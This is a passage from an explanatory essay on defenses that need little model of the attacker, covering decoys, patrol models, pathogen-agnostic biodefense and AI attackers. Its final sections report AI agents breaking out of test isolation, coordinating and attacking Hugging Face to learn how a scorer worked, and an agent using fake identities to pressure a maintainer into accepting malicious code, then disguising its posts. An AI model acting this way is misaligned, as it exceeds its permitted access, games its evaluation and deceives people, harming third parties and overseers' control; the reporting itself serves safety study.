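These experiments show that a good behavior model can beat a cautious plan and that a poor one can do worse than having no model. Neither paper tested a pure worst-case defense, so the experiments don't show how much either approach gains over one. The researchers also knew the attackers' rewards exactly because they had set them, whereas a hospital would have to estimate what a criminal would gain from its records.

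*Monotonic Maximin* presents a compromise that assumes only that attackers choose a better target at least as often as a worse one. In computer simulations, this method was more robust than MATCH or quantal response against any attacker who fits that assumption. The defender doesn't have to estimate λ, but still has to know which targets attackers find better.

Adding psychological theory to these models has had mixed results. *Prospect theory* is an influential account of how people judge risks, including how they misjudge probabilities. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reports that models combining it with SUQR predicted people better than SUQR alone. But people misjudged probabilities differently than the theory predicts, so a defender who had relied on the theory without collecting data would have got this wrong.

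### Patrols against poachers

Poaching is well suited to behavior models because poachers set snares often and rangers record the ones they find. In April 2014, rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park tested PAWS, patrol software based on a model in which poachers make imperfect decisions.

In 2017, Debarun Kar and colleagues compared 41 models on the park's records. Decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no tests, predicted poaching better than models resembling quantal response. In a one-month field test of the new system, rangers found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares. These finds were encouraging, but the test had no comparison group, so it is hard to know what rangers would have found on their usual routes.

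Shahrzad Gholami and colleagues reported a more careful test the same year. Rangers patrolled more than 450 square kilometers for five months, including areas where a newer model predicted a lot of snaring and areas where it predicted little. They found more snares and more trapped animals in the areas where the model predicted a lot of snaring.

The trial is good evidence that data can predict where poachers will go, and the successful models used even less psychology than SUQR. It doesn't show that the patrols worked better than a worst-case plan, or that they reduced poaching, since poachers may have moved their snares. The method also needs plentiful data. Ford, Nguyen and colleagues object in *Beware the Soothsayer* that earlier behavior models relied on large training datasets that are unrealistic in the field. Unlike a park, which may record hundreds of snares in a year, a power company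 may have no records of attacks on its own substations.

### Decoys that don't depend on psychology

One of the most common deceptions in computer security, the *honeypot*, can work with almost no model of the attacker's mind, even though deception seems to require such a model more than any other kind of defense. A honeypot is a computer or account that exists only for intruders to find. Employees have no reason to use it, so any contact is suspicious.

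An ordinary alarm has to separate attacks from legitimate activity. If it examines a million connections a day and wrongly flags one in ten thousand, the hospital's staff have to look into 100 false alarms. A decoy causes very few false alarms, apart from those due to a lost employee or a maintenance program that contacts every machine on the network.

Suppose the hospital has 50 real computers and adds 50 decoys that look the same from outside. An intruder who tries five machines at random has a probability of

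(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 2.8%

of avoiding every decoy. The hospital therefore has about a 97% chance of getting a warning, whatever the intruder believes about the network. The intruder may even know that half the machines are decoys, as long as the list of which ones stays secret. That list works like the key in Kerckhoffs' principle. The jeweller's decoy safe lacked this protection because there was only one.

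The calculation assumes that intruders can't tell the machines apart, which is an assumption about what they can observe. Cryptographers' indistinguishability game suggests a way to test it. A tester receives one real machine and one decoy and has to say which is which, and the decoys are good if no tester does much better than guessing. An engineer could improve them by copying the settings of real machines, without judging what a human would find convincing. Traffic may be the hardest thing to copy. An intruder who can watch the network can easily spot a machine that nobody uses, so the hospital would have to generate realistic traffic and keep it from setting off the alarm.

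### Telling attackers about the decoys

The Tularosa study tested decoys on professional red-teamers, like the ones who attacked DARPA's helicopter. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed the results for 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. Each red-teamer spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real computers. For about half of them, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but resisted every exploit. The researchers also told about half of each group that the network might use deception.

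The table shows the average number of successful exploits participants reported and the number of EternalBlue attacks a detection program found on real machines. EternalBlue is a well-known Windows exploit.

| Group | People | Successes reported | EternalBlue attacks on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
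| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The decoys helped. In the groups that had them, 52% of the commands directed at a specific machine went to a decoy, and everyone set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. However, a single packet of data was enough to trigger an alarm, and a broad scan of the network would have reached every decoy. An intruder who avoided scanning might have stayed hidden longer.

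Warning people about decoys that didn't exist had no statistically significant effect on their progress, although some blamed their failures on the imaginary deception. Warning people about real decoys didn't help them either. Only one participant correctly identified any decoy, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. In an earlier pilot described in a USENIX article, experts who knew about the decoys grew more cautious and avoided machines running Windows XP, but were no better at telling which machines were fake.

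It is less clear whether the warning made the decoys more effective, which is what Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest. People who were warned attempted fewer logins on decoys, which the researchers interpret as slower progress. They also touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for people who weren't warned. The researchers think the warned group was hunting for the deception, but concede that the warning may have made the decoys worse at delaying them. The study made many comparisons and omitted those without significant results, so its borderline findings deserve some caution. The important result for a defender is that the decoys still worked when attackers had been told to expect deception.

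### Traps that exploit biases

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, is funding a much more psychological approach. Its ReSCIND program began in 2023 and aims to waste attackers' time by exploiting their *cognitive biases*, which are systematic errors in judgment. IARPA says on its *ReSCIND* page that the program has carried out more than 20 studies with human subjects.

Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, had 61 skilled participants attack a simulated company network for two days. In two of the three rounds, the network contained traps aimed at specific biases. One was a file of login details that seemed to come from an earlier intruder. The researchers expected this risky shortcut to appeal to people who were afraid of losing progress. Other traps were ordinary accounts with names ending in "-adm", which made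 them look like administrators' accounts. These targeted *base rate neglect*, the tendency to trust surface details and ignore how likely something was to begin with.

Participants who faced traps didn't get as far into the network, though the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0495). In the two later rounds, participants aimed 68% of their commands at machines on the route to the most valuable data when there were no traps, and 50% when there were. The traps also led to more alerts from intrusion detection software. But the fake administrator accounts caused no significant change in how people used such accounts, and a trap that closed the attacker's session didn't lead to more login attempts.

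For *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025), Hitaj, Denker and colleagues ran hacking contests at conferences in Bangkok and Turin. In one challenge, some players saw a log in which half the entries mentioned a secure administration page and only a tenth mentioned the upload page that had the flaw. The researchers expected players to read too much into this small sample. Players who faced such traps spent an average of 31 seconds on pages without a flaw, compared with about 10 seconds for the others. Only one of the two challenges designed to exploit this bias diverted players significantly.

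Neither experiment establishes that biases caused the effects. In Beltz and colleagues' control round, the network had no extra files or accounts, and in the contest challenge, the comparison group saw no log. Any plausible distraction might have slowed attackers, and even a perfectly rational player would check a page that appeared repeatedly in a log. To isolate the effect of a bias, researchers would have to compare each trap with an equally plausible decoy that doesn't exploit the bias. Beltz and colleagues also ran their rounds months apart, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

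*The Cyberpsychology of Hackers*, from GrammaTech, which led one of the ReSCIND teams, says that established psychological principles may not always apply in computer settings. If so, defenders couldn't just rely on a textbook's list of biases and would have to test each trap on skilled attackers.

### How long the advantage lasts

The museum guard who stays with the painting saves 20/7 per attempted theft, compared with the worst-case plan, while the thief keeps going for the painting. Once the thief switches to the vase, the guard loses 4 per attempt instead of 20/7, which is 8/7 more. The earlier saving is two and a half times this extra loss, so if the thief tries once a week, four weeks of savings are gone ten weeks after the switch.

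A guard who notices the missing vases can return to the worst-case plan and keep most of what the prediction saved. Rangers can also correct course, because they find snares all the time and can update their model. But with a rare disaster, the first sign that attackers have changed their behavior may be the attack the defender most wanted to prevent.

SUQR is less fragile than the guard's assumption because it predicts how attackers respond when coverage changes. But players in the experiments had no reason to mislead the researchers. An attacker who knew that defenders were fitting a model to past attacks could stage low-effort attacks in one place to draw guards away from another.

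The evidence about deception covers even less time: participants had one day in the Tularosa study and two in Beltz and colleagues' experiment. Hitaj and colleagues write that attackers who learn of decoys can rapidly change their strategies. The Tularosa results suggest that a general warning isn't enough for attackers to do this, at least within a day. With several weeks, an attacker could look for machines without traffic, or buy the same decoy software and study it. The hospital could respond by changing which machines are decoys and making them harder to distinguish from real ones, which is engineering work.

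Beltz and colleagues expect traps based on biases to be harder to discover because they work below conscious awareness, but they didn't test this on people who knew about the traps. Some of these traps look easy to defeat. A short command shows whether an account has administrator rights, and an attacker who adds it to a script will run it every time, regardless of any bias. An AI agent might not have the bias at all. The hospital would then need a different trap, and someone who understands attackers well enough to design it.

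## Whether biodefense can ignore who might attack

A government that stockpiles vaccines has to guess which disease an attacker would choose, because each vaccine works against one disease or a few close relatives. An attacker who knows what is in the stockpile can choose a disease it doesn't cover. An air filter in a hospital waiting room doesn't require that guess, because it removes particles that carry any airborne germ, including new ones.

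Vaccines, drugs and tests for a particular germ are *threat-specific* defenses. Filters, ventilation, germ-killing light, respirators and broad genetic sequencing of wastewater are *pathogen-agnostic*, which means they work without anyone knowing which germ is coming.

### Preparing for a list of diseases

Since 2004, a US program called Project BioShield has bought vaccines and drugs that have too few ordinary customers to attract manufacturers. Before the program buys one, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) normally has to issue a *material threat determination*, a finding that a particular agent could harm enough Americans to affect national security. DHS has also assessed agents one at a time, and the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes these assessments as plausible, severe scenarios for estimating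 how many people an attack would expose.

A list gives manufacturers a specific product to make. A matched vaccine also protects people wherever they go, and it can work against diseases that don't spread through the air. But it has to be ready in time. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, MIT biologist Esvelt (2022) notes that the G7 countries want a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new pandemic virus. Scientists sequenced the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and 100 days later it had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. Esvelt expects a virus released in several airports at once to spread considerably faster. He also thinks capable attackers could design a pathogen to resist publicly known vaccines and drugs. He therefore wants governments to keep investing in medicine but rely mainly on preventing infection.

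### How clean air lowers the risk

Engineers often estimate the risk of catching an airborne disease indoors with the *Wells-Riley equation*:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q).

P is the probability that a person in the room becomes infected. I is the number of infectious people, p the volume of air each person breathes per hour, t the number of hours, and Q the volume of clean air that enters the room per hour. Each infectious person breathes out q *quanta* per hour. One quantum is the average dose at which 63% of people become infected.

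Suppose one infectious patient sits for two hours in a waiting room of 150 cubic meters, and everyone breathes half a cubic meter an hour. Three air changes an hour supply 450 cubic meters of clean air. If the patient breathes out 30 quanta an hour, each of the others has a risk of

1 − e^(−30 × 0.5 × 2 / 450) ≈ 6.4%.

The table repeats the calculation for more clean air and for more contagious diseases.

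| Quanta per hour | 3 air changes | 12 air changes | 38 air changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 49% | 15% | 5.1% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 81% | 41% |

More clean air lowers the risk in every row, and when the risk is small, doubling the clean air roughly halves it. An engineer can rely on this without knowing which disease the patient has. But how much clean air is enough depends on q, so someone has to decide how contagious a disease the hospital should prepare for. In *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) expect engineered pathogens to be far more infectious than natural ones, so they want defenses that clean the air faster and more completely.

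Opening windows and doors can supply some of this air at almost no cost. Lerner and colleagues cite a study of eight hospitals in which doing so gave a median of 28 air changes an hour, more than twice the 12 that mechanical systems usually supply in high-risk hospital areas. Few hospitals could do that in a cold winter. Filters and germ-killing light can provide *equivalent air changes*, which lower the concentration of live germs as much as the same amount of outdoor air would. Ventilation is closer to being pathogen-agnostic than light is, because some germs survive light better than others, so the number of equivalent air changes it provides depends on the germ.

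For the most contagious diseases, Esvelt would add respirators. He estimates that someone who shares a small room with an infected person might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units, and that a battery-powered respirator with an excellent filter would cut this to between one and six. Even that might be enough to infect the wearer, so he suggests putting germicidal lights inside the respirator. He would give this equipment, which still has to be developed, to the roughly 10% of Americans who keep food, water, power, policing and health care going.

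### Light that kills germs

*Far-ultraviolet light*, or far-UVC, has a wavelength of about 222 nanometers. It damages viruses and bacteria, but the outermost layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb most of it before it reaches living cells. A hospital could therefore use it in occupied rooms.

Columbia University's *New Type of Ultraviolet Light Makes Indoor Air as Safe as Outdoors* describes a test in which British and American researchers continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber with about three air changes an hour. Far-UVC lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by 92%, which Physics World's *Far-UVC light zaps airborne pathogens in realistic conditions* equates to 35 air changes an hour. The two figures agree, because adding 35 air changes to the original 3 would leave 3/38, or about 8%, of the bacteria.

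*The impact of far-UVC on pathogen reduction in healthcare facility built environments*, a 2026 review, found strong laboratory results but limited evidence from buildings that people use.

In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) studied 635 residents of 12 Danish care homes over six months. One home had far-UVC lamps in its common rooms, another had them in its bedrooms as well, and ten had none. After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections that needed hospital treatment than the homes without lamps. The home with more lamps had only 31% fewer, a result also compatible with a doubling of infections.

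The home with fewer lamps had the best result, which would be odd if the lamps alone explained the difference. The researchers had not assigned the homes at random, and that home cleaned its common rooms every day, while the other home with lamps did so weekly. The count also included urinary tract infections, which often come from a patient's own bacteria. At least one author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the 88% is probably much too high.

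An Australian trial had a stronger design but tested conventional ultraviolet light, which kills germs as air passes through a disinfection zone. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) divided the common areas of four care homes into pairs of zones, randomly chose which zone in each pair would start with the devices on, and later switched them. Respiratory infections were 9% less frequent with the devices on, which was not statistically significant. A later analysis of the trend over the whole study found a significant reduction of 12%. The trial was designed to detect a 50% reduction, so it could easily miss a small one. The devices also did not disinfect the air in residents' bedrooms, where some people may have caught their infections.

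Safety rules limit how bright the lamps can be. Esvelt writes that overhead lights can remove more than 90% of germs "in seconds", and that this takes 1 to 2 millijoules of light per square centimeter. The Danish common rooms received an average of about 1.27 microwatts per square centimeter. At that rate, the dose takes

1,000 / 1.27 ≈ 790 seconds, or about 13 minutes,

and twice as long for 2 millijoules. Cleaning the air in seconds would require much stronger light than the Danish trial used, which is one reason Esvelt wants more safety research and, if it goes well, higher exposure limits.

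The light can also create ozone, which irritates the lungs and can react with other chemicals to form fine particles. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a small conference room. According to slides on the FDA's website, the effect on air quality is significant only when lamps exceed current dose limits in very airtight rooms.

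In *Cost-benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*, Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026) conclude from a model of Switzerland and Germany that the lamps are highly cost-effective in both normal winters and pandemics, but that they need real-world validation. Damon Binder has argued that filters are cheaper at current prices for the same number of equivalent air changes. *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* disputes this. Until better trials settle how well far-UVC works, Lerner and colleagues recommend portable air cleaners and conventional ultraviolet light in the upper part of the room, above people's heads, which seems sensible for the hospital.

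### Looking for anything that grows

An ordinary laboratory test looks for a genetic sequence chosen in advance. *Untargeted sequencing* reads a sample of all the genetic material in wastewater, most of which comes from harmless organisms. A computer then searches for fragments that become exponentially more common, as those from a pandemic virus would. Esvelt wants airports to do this every day and share the results.

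Suppose a laboratory reads a billion fragments a day, and one fragment in ten million comes from the virus when 1% of travelers have it. The laboratory would then see about 100 viral fragments a day. When only one traveler in 10,000 had the virus, it would see about one, which is too few to show a trend. If infections double every four days, going from one in 10,000 to one in 100 takes

log₂(100) × 4 ≈ 27 days.

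Reading ten times as many fragments would reveal the same pattern about 13 days sooner (log₂(10) × 4). Each further tenfold increase would gain only another 13 days, much as a fuzzer needs more and more machines to find each new flaw.

Esvelt estimated in 2022 that monitoring all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network at airports around the world might cost as little as tens of millions. These are projections rather than actual operating costs, though the price of sequencing has been falling. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to develop this kind of monitoring, now operates as SecureBio Detection, according to SecureBio's *Securing the future against catastrophic pandemics*. The method detects a virus only after it has begun to spread, and only if enough of its genetic material reaches the samples. It also needs people who will act on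 a warning before many patients fall ill.

### Where attackers come back

An attacker who learns which sequences a targeted test looks for may be able to avoid them. Esvelt therefore wants untargeted sequencing to raise the first alarm and targeted tests to map the spread afterwards. He argues that no attacker could hide exponential growth, because a pandemic can't happen without it. This is a worst-case defense whose capability model covers anything that spreads. An attack that doesn't spread from person to person falls outside the model, so hospitals still have to notice unusual illnesses.

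A deliberate release may also begin differently from a natural outbreak. The waiting-room calculation assumes the germs come from one patient and mix evenly with the air. An attacker could start outbreaks in several places at once or expose people to more germs than a patient would breathe out. An engineer can represent this with larger values in the equation, but it is hard to know how large they should be. As with the power grid, the engineer can repeat the calculation for a range of attacks and let officials choose which to prepare for.

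Esvelt sorts possible attackers by motive. He expects powerful nations to be interested mainly in scientific knowledge, rogue states in deterring others, and extremists in coercion. "Zealots", who want mass death, are the only group he thinks can't be deterred at all. He uses these categories to plan how to delay an attack, for example by restricting access to dangerous information. They have almost no role in his plans for sequencing, respirators or light, which have to work against all four groups.

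Those plans depend more on understanding the people they protect. Esvelt wants respirators to be comfortable and even stylish, because workers have to be willing to wear them. Lerner and colleagues warn that people may stop maintaining equipment once they no longer feel threatened, and in the Danish trial someone had unplugged a few of the lamps. A mind-free system could design the lamps, but someone would have to tell it that people sometimes unplug them.

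### Assigning probabilities to terrorists' choices

Governments can't pay for every defense, and deciding which diseases to prepare for can require considering the attacker's choices after all. In 2006 DHS completed a risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents. It used an *event tree*, a diagram in which each branch represents one way an attack could develop. The tree had 17 stages, including the terrorists' choice of target and agent. At each stage, experts estimated the probability of every option, as they might for an earthquake or a reactor failure.

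The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed the method in 2008 and recommended that officials not base decisions on it until DHS corrected its flaws. Its main objection was that terrorists observe defenses and choose accordingly, so the probability that they take a particular course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input." The council also found mathematical errors and needless complexity. DHS had published only relative risks, so a reader could not tell whether the highest-ranked agent threatened a thousand people or a million.

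Suppose an attack requires four choices, each with ten options that the experts consider equally likely. Each combination has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If one combination would kill a million people and the others nobody, the expected number of deaths per attack is 100. But an attacker who can work out which combination is deadliest will choose it, which raises the expected number to a million.

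Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) apply this reasoning to September 11, 2001 in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They write that experts would have given low probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to planes as the weapon, and that multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. That isn't quite fair to event trees, which add up the risks of all the branches, so a low probability for one branch isn't a mistake in itself. The more serious problem is that attackers adapt, so a ranking of diseases by risk may no longer apply once the government stockpiles a vaccine for the top one. Brown and Cox later made a similar objection in their dispute with Ezell and colleagues over risk formulas.

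The council suggested three replacements, including a defender-attacker-defender model like the one Brown and colleagues used for power lines. Brown was on the review committee. DHS (2008) accepted most of the conclusions as actionable and said it had already adopted several, but it disputed the claim that event trees are unsuitable for terrorism.

All three replacements still depend on an assumption about what terrorists want. If terrorists want to kill as many people as possible, the calculation is a worst case, and the analyst needs to know only what they can do. If they want to coerce a government, as Esvelt's extremists do, they may choose something less deadly, and the worst case may be a poor guide to which vaccine to buy first.

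Clean air avoids part of this problem, because preventing ordinary diseases can justify its cost. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the US economy about $300 billion in 2017, or about $2,000 per worker. If cleaner air prevented 9% of that, the reduction in the Australian trial, an employer could save up to $180 per worker each year even without an attack. The figure is very rough, since the trial took place in care homes rather than offices. A stockpile of respirators has no everyday benefit, so deciding whether to buy one requires some judgment about how likely a catastrophe is.

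### Measuring what attackers can do

Analysts can measure an attacker's abilities more directly than the attacker's choices, and the National Research Council accepted resources and technological facts as proper inputs to a risk assessment. One such fact is how much AI helps someone without laboratory training. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the skills a biological attack might require. Some could use the internet and language models from mid-2025, and the others only the internet.

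About 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the group without it completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, and its results may not apply to experts or to newer models. But the trial measured ability, which defenders would otherwise have to guess, and it did so without anyone needing to know why a person would want to attack. Defenders would have to repeat it as models improve.

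### Testing the checks on DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. This threat-specific defense may miss a sequence that differs from those on the list but does the same thing.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested for this gap with four DNA synthesis companies (*The Paraphrase Project*). They used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer and checked whether the screening software flagged them (WBHM, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*). Microsoft's 2025 publication of the same title reports that thousands went undetected. The researchers and companies then updated the software, which afterwards caught about 97% of the variants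 that seemed most likely to work.

In the test, the researchers took the attacker's role without imagining an attacker. One program generated alternatives and another checked them, as in fuzzing, so a system that doesn't model adversaries could probably do the same job. The 97% applies only to variants from the methods the researchers tried, and someone with a different method might do better or worse. The researchers also relied on computer predictions to judge which variants would work, and these are less reliable than laboratory tests.

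The variants also all started from known dangerous proteins. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers predicting harmful proteins that nobody has made yet a significant future challenge. Software would have to tell what a protein does from its sequence, which is a difficult problem in biology whether or not anyone intends harm.

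## Whether AI attackers make knowledge of AI systems necessary

In biodefense the thinking attacker is a person, but in computer security it is increasingly an *AI agent*, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps. A mind-free system might have to protect a hospital from such agents without being allowed to understand them, because the full restriction covers AI minds as well as human ones. According to Arbital, one reason for including AI minds is to make it harder for the system to improve itself.

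It is unclear how much knowledge of AI the restriction would exclude, because an engineer can measure or prove things about the calculation a language model performs without describing what the model believes or wants.

### What AI attackers can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over. The table shows results AISI published in May and December 2026.

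| Range | Network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended; the attack takes 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Also small and undefended | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security controls and no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI's cyber range Zero Energy took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

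AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models ran without the safeguards that public users face. The simulated company also had no security staff to notice an intruder. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though it did not give them any passwords (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). In a separate test by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

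Real attackers were using weaker models more than a year earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so humans may have done more of the work than it estimated.

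### The same attacker with larger numbers

One response is that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous without changing what defenders have to do. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came close to this view after the Zero Energy result. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said that the tools to protect against both conventional and AI-powered attacks "already exist" and that only the urgency is new. GTG-1002 also fits this view, since the group relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available hacking tools.

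If this is right, a defender needs only a capability model with larger numbers in it. How much the numbers matter depends on the defense. Suppose each attempt to break into the hospital has an independent 1% chance of success, and a criminal group can afford five attempts. Its chance of getting in at least once is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

If AI lets the group afford 500 attempts, the chance becomes

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

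The jeweller's lock has the same weakness, because a burglar who works ten times as fast will open it long before the police arrive. A worst-case defense holds up much better. If an attacker can try keys a million times faster, a 128-bit key is still about as strong as a 108-bit key was before. Making a thousand copies of the hospital's login page gets an attacker no further against passkeys than making one.

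Defenders can measure the capabilities of AI attackers without studying how a model thinks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two models have since exceeded that trend. OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability is also a capability model, and its definition doesn't refer to the AI's goals. An AI can reach the threshold by developing working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

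AISI's account of Zero Energy is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI adds only speed and scale. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, and Help Net Security reports that none of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behavior. This is a serious problem for a defender who prepares for a list of known techniques, but less serious for one who assumes that an attacker can send a server any message, because that assumption already covers tricks nobody has invented. The models compromised the network through flaws its builders didn't know about, including their own setup error, and the builders would not have located those flaws by better understanding how the models think.

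### Goals that nobody expected

The opposing view is that AI attackers pursue strange goals and fail in strange ways, so defenders who expect a spy or a thief will prepare badly. An attack in July 2026 is the best evidence for this view.

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, began exchanging messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on its servers.

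METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

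METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which it says were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Its data was also missing a small part of the activity. The motive is still fairly well supported, because the agents in the transcripts wrote out their reasoning at length.

A behavior model based on past intrusions would probably not have predicted that anyone would attack Hugging Face to learn how a test was marked. But the company didn't need to predict the motive, because outsiders should not be able to run code on its servers for any reason. A server that prevented this would have stopped these agents as well as ordinary thieves.

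The agents' cooperation matters more to an engineer. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR found that more than 90% of the agents who had been on the message board for some hours before the attack quickly joined the attack. A defender who counted on attackers to work separately, or to protect themselves, would have been wrong. A capability model can include both facts, just as it can include the nuclear regulator's assumption that attackers are willing to die. It would include the assumptions that attackers share everything they learn and that losing one of them hinders the others almost not at all.

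### An agent that pressured a maintainer

AISI's *Incident Report* found that, in the same month, agents AISI was testing acted against people outside the test. AISI had given the agents internet access and run one security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the contribution in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a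 technical barrier.

The agent's goal was again peculiar, since it was trying to solve its test challenge, but its method was much the same as that of Jia Tan and the accounts that pressed xz's maintainer. Their campaign lasted two years, while the unsanctioned behavior in AISI's test lasted four days. The same defenses would limit the damage from either. The agent used its knowledge of maintainers' psychology, but a defender can protect a project without understanding the agent equally well.

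Knowledge of how AI agents behave would have been most useful to the organizations running the tests. In both incidents, many of the agents had impossible tasks or wrongly thought that their task had no permitted solution. AISI sees good reason to think that a near-impossible task makes models more likely to break rules, although some of its agents broke rules even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI's main remedies don't depend on this crude model of behavior. The institute is tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, and it wants evaluators to assume that any capable model may try to go beyond its task.

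### A classifier with a guarantee

The hospital may also have its own AI systems to protect. Suppose it uses an *image classifier*, a program that sorts photographs of skin into "harmless" and "refer to a doctor". Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes to an image too small for a person to see can make such programs give a wrong answer. Engineers first responded by training classifiers on the known attacks, but attackers found others.

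*Randomized smoothing* avoids this contest. The program makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can change the photograph without changing the result. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of the noisy copies come out as "harmless", then no change smaller than

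R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can make another answer more common. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's color values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof works because changing the photograph only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If an attacker moves the cloud by a distance *r*, the share of "harmless" answers falls at worst to

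Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the copies in agreement, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With 99% in agreement, it is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. In practice the program estimates *p* from a large sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

This attacker is defined as every change up to a certain size, which involves about as little psychology as possible. The proof also requires no knowledge of how the classifier works, only that it takes in images and gives answers. A mind-free system could therefore design this defense even under the strictest reading of its restriction.

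However, the guarantee covers only small changes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against changes smaller than 0.5, and for 12% against changes smaller than 3. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the first figure to 71%. At the size these programs use, an ImageNet photograph has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 color values. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

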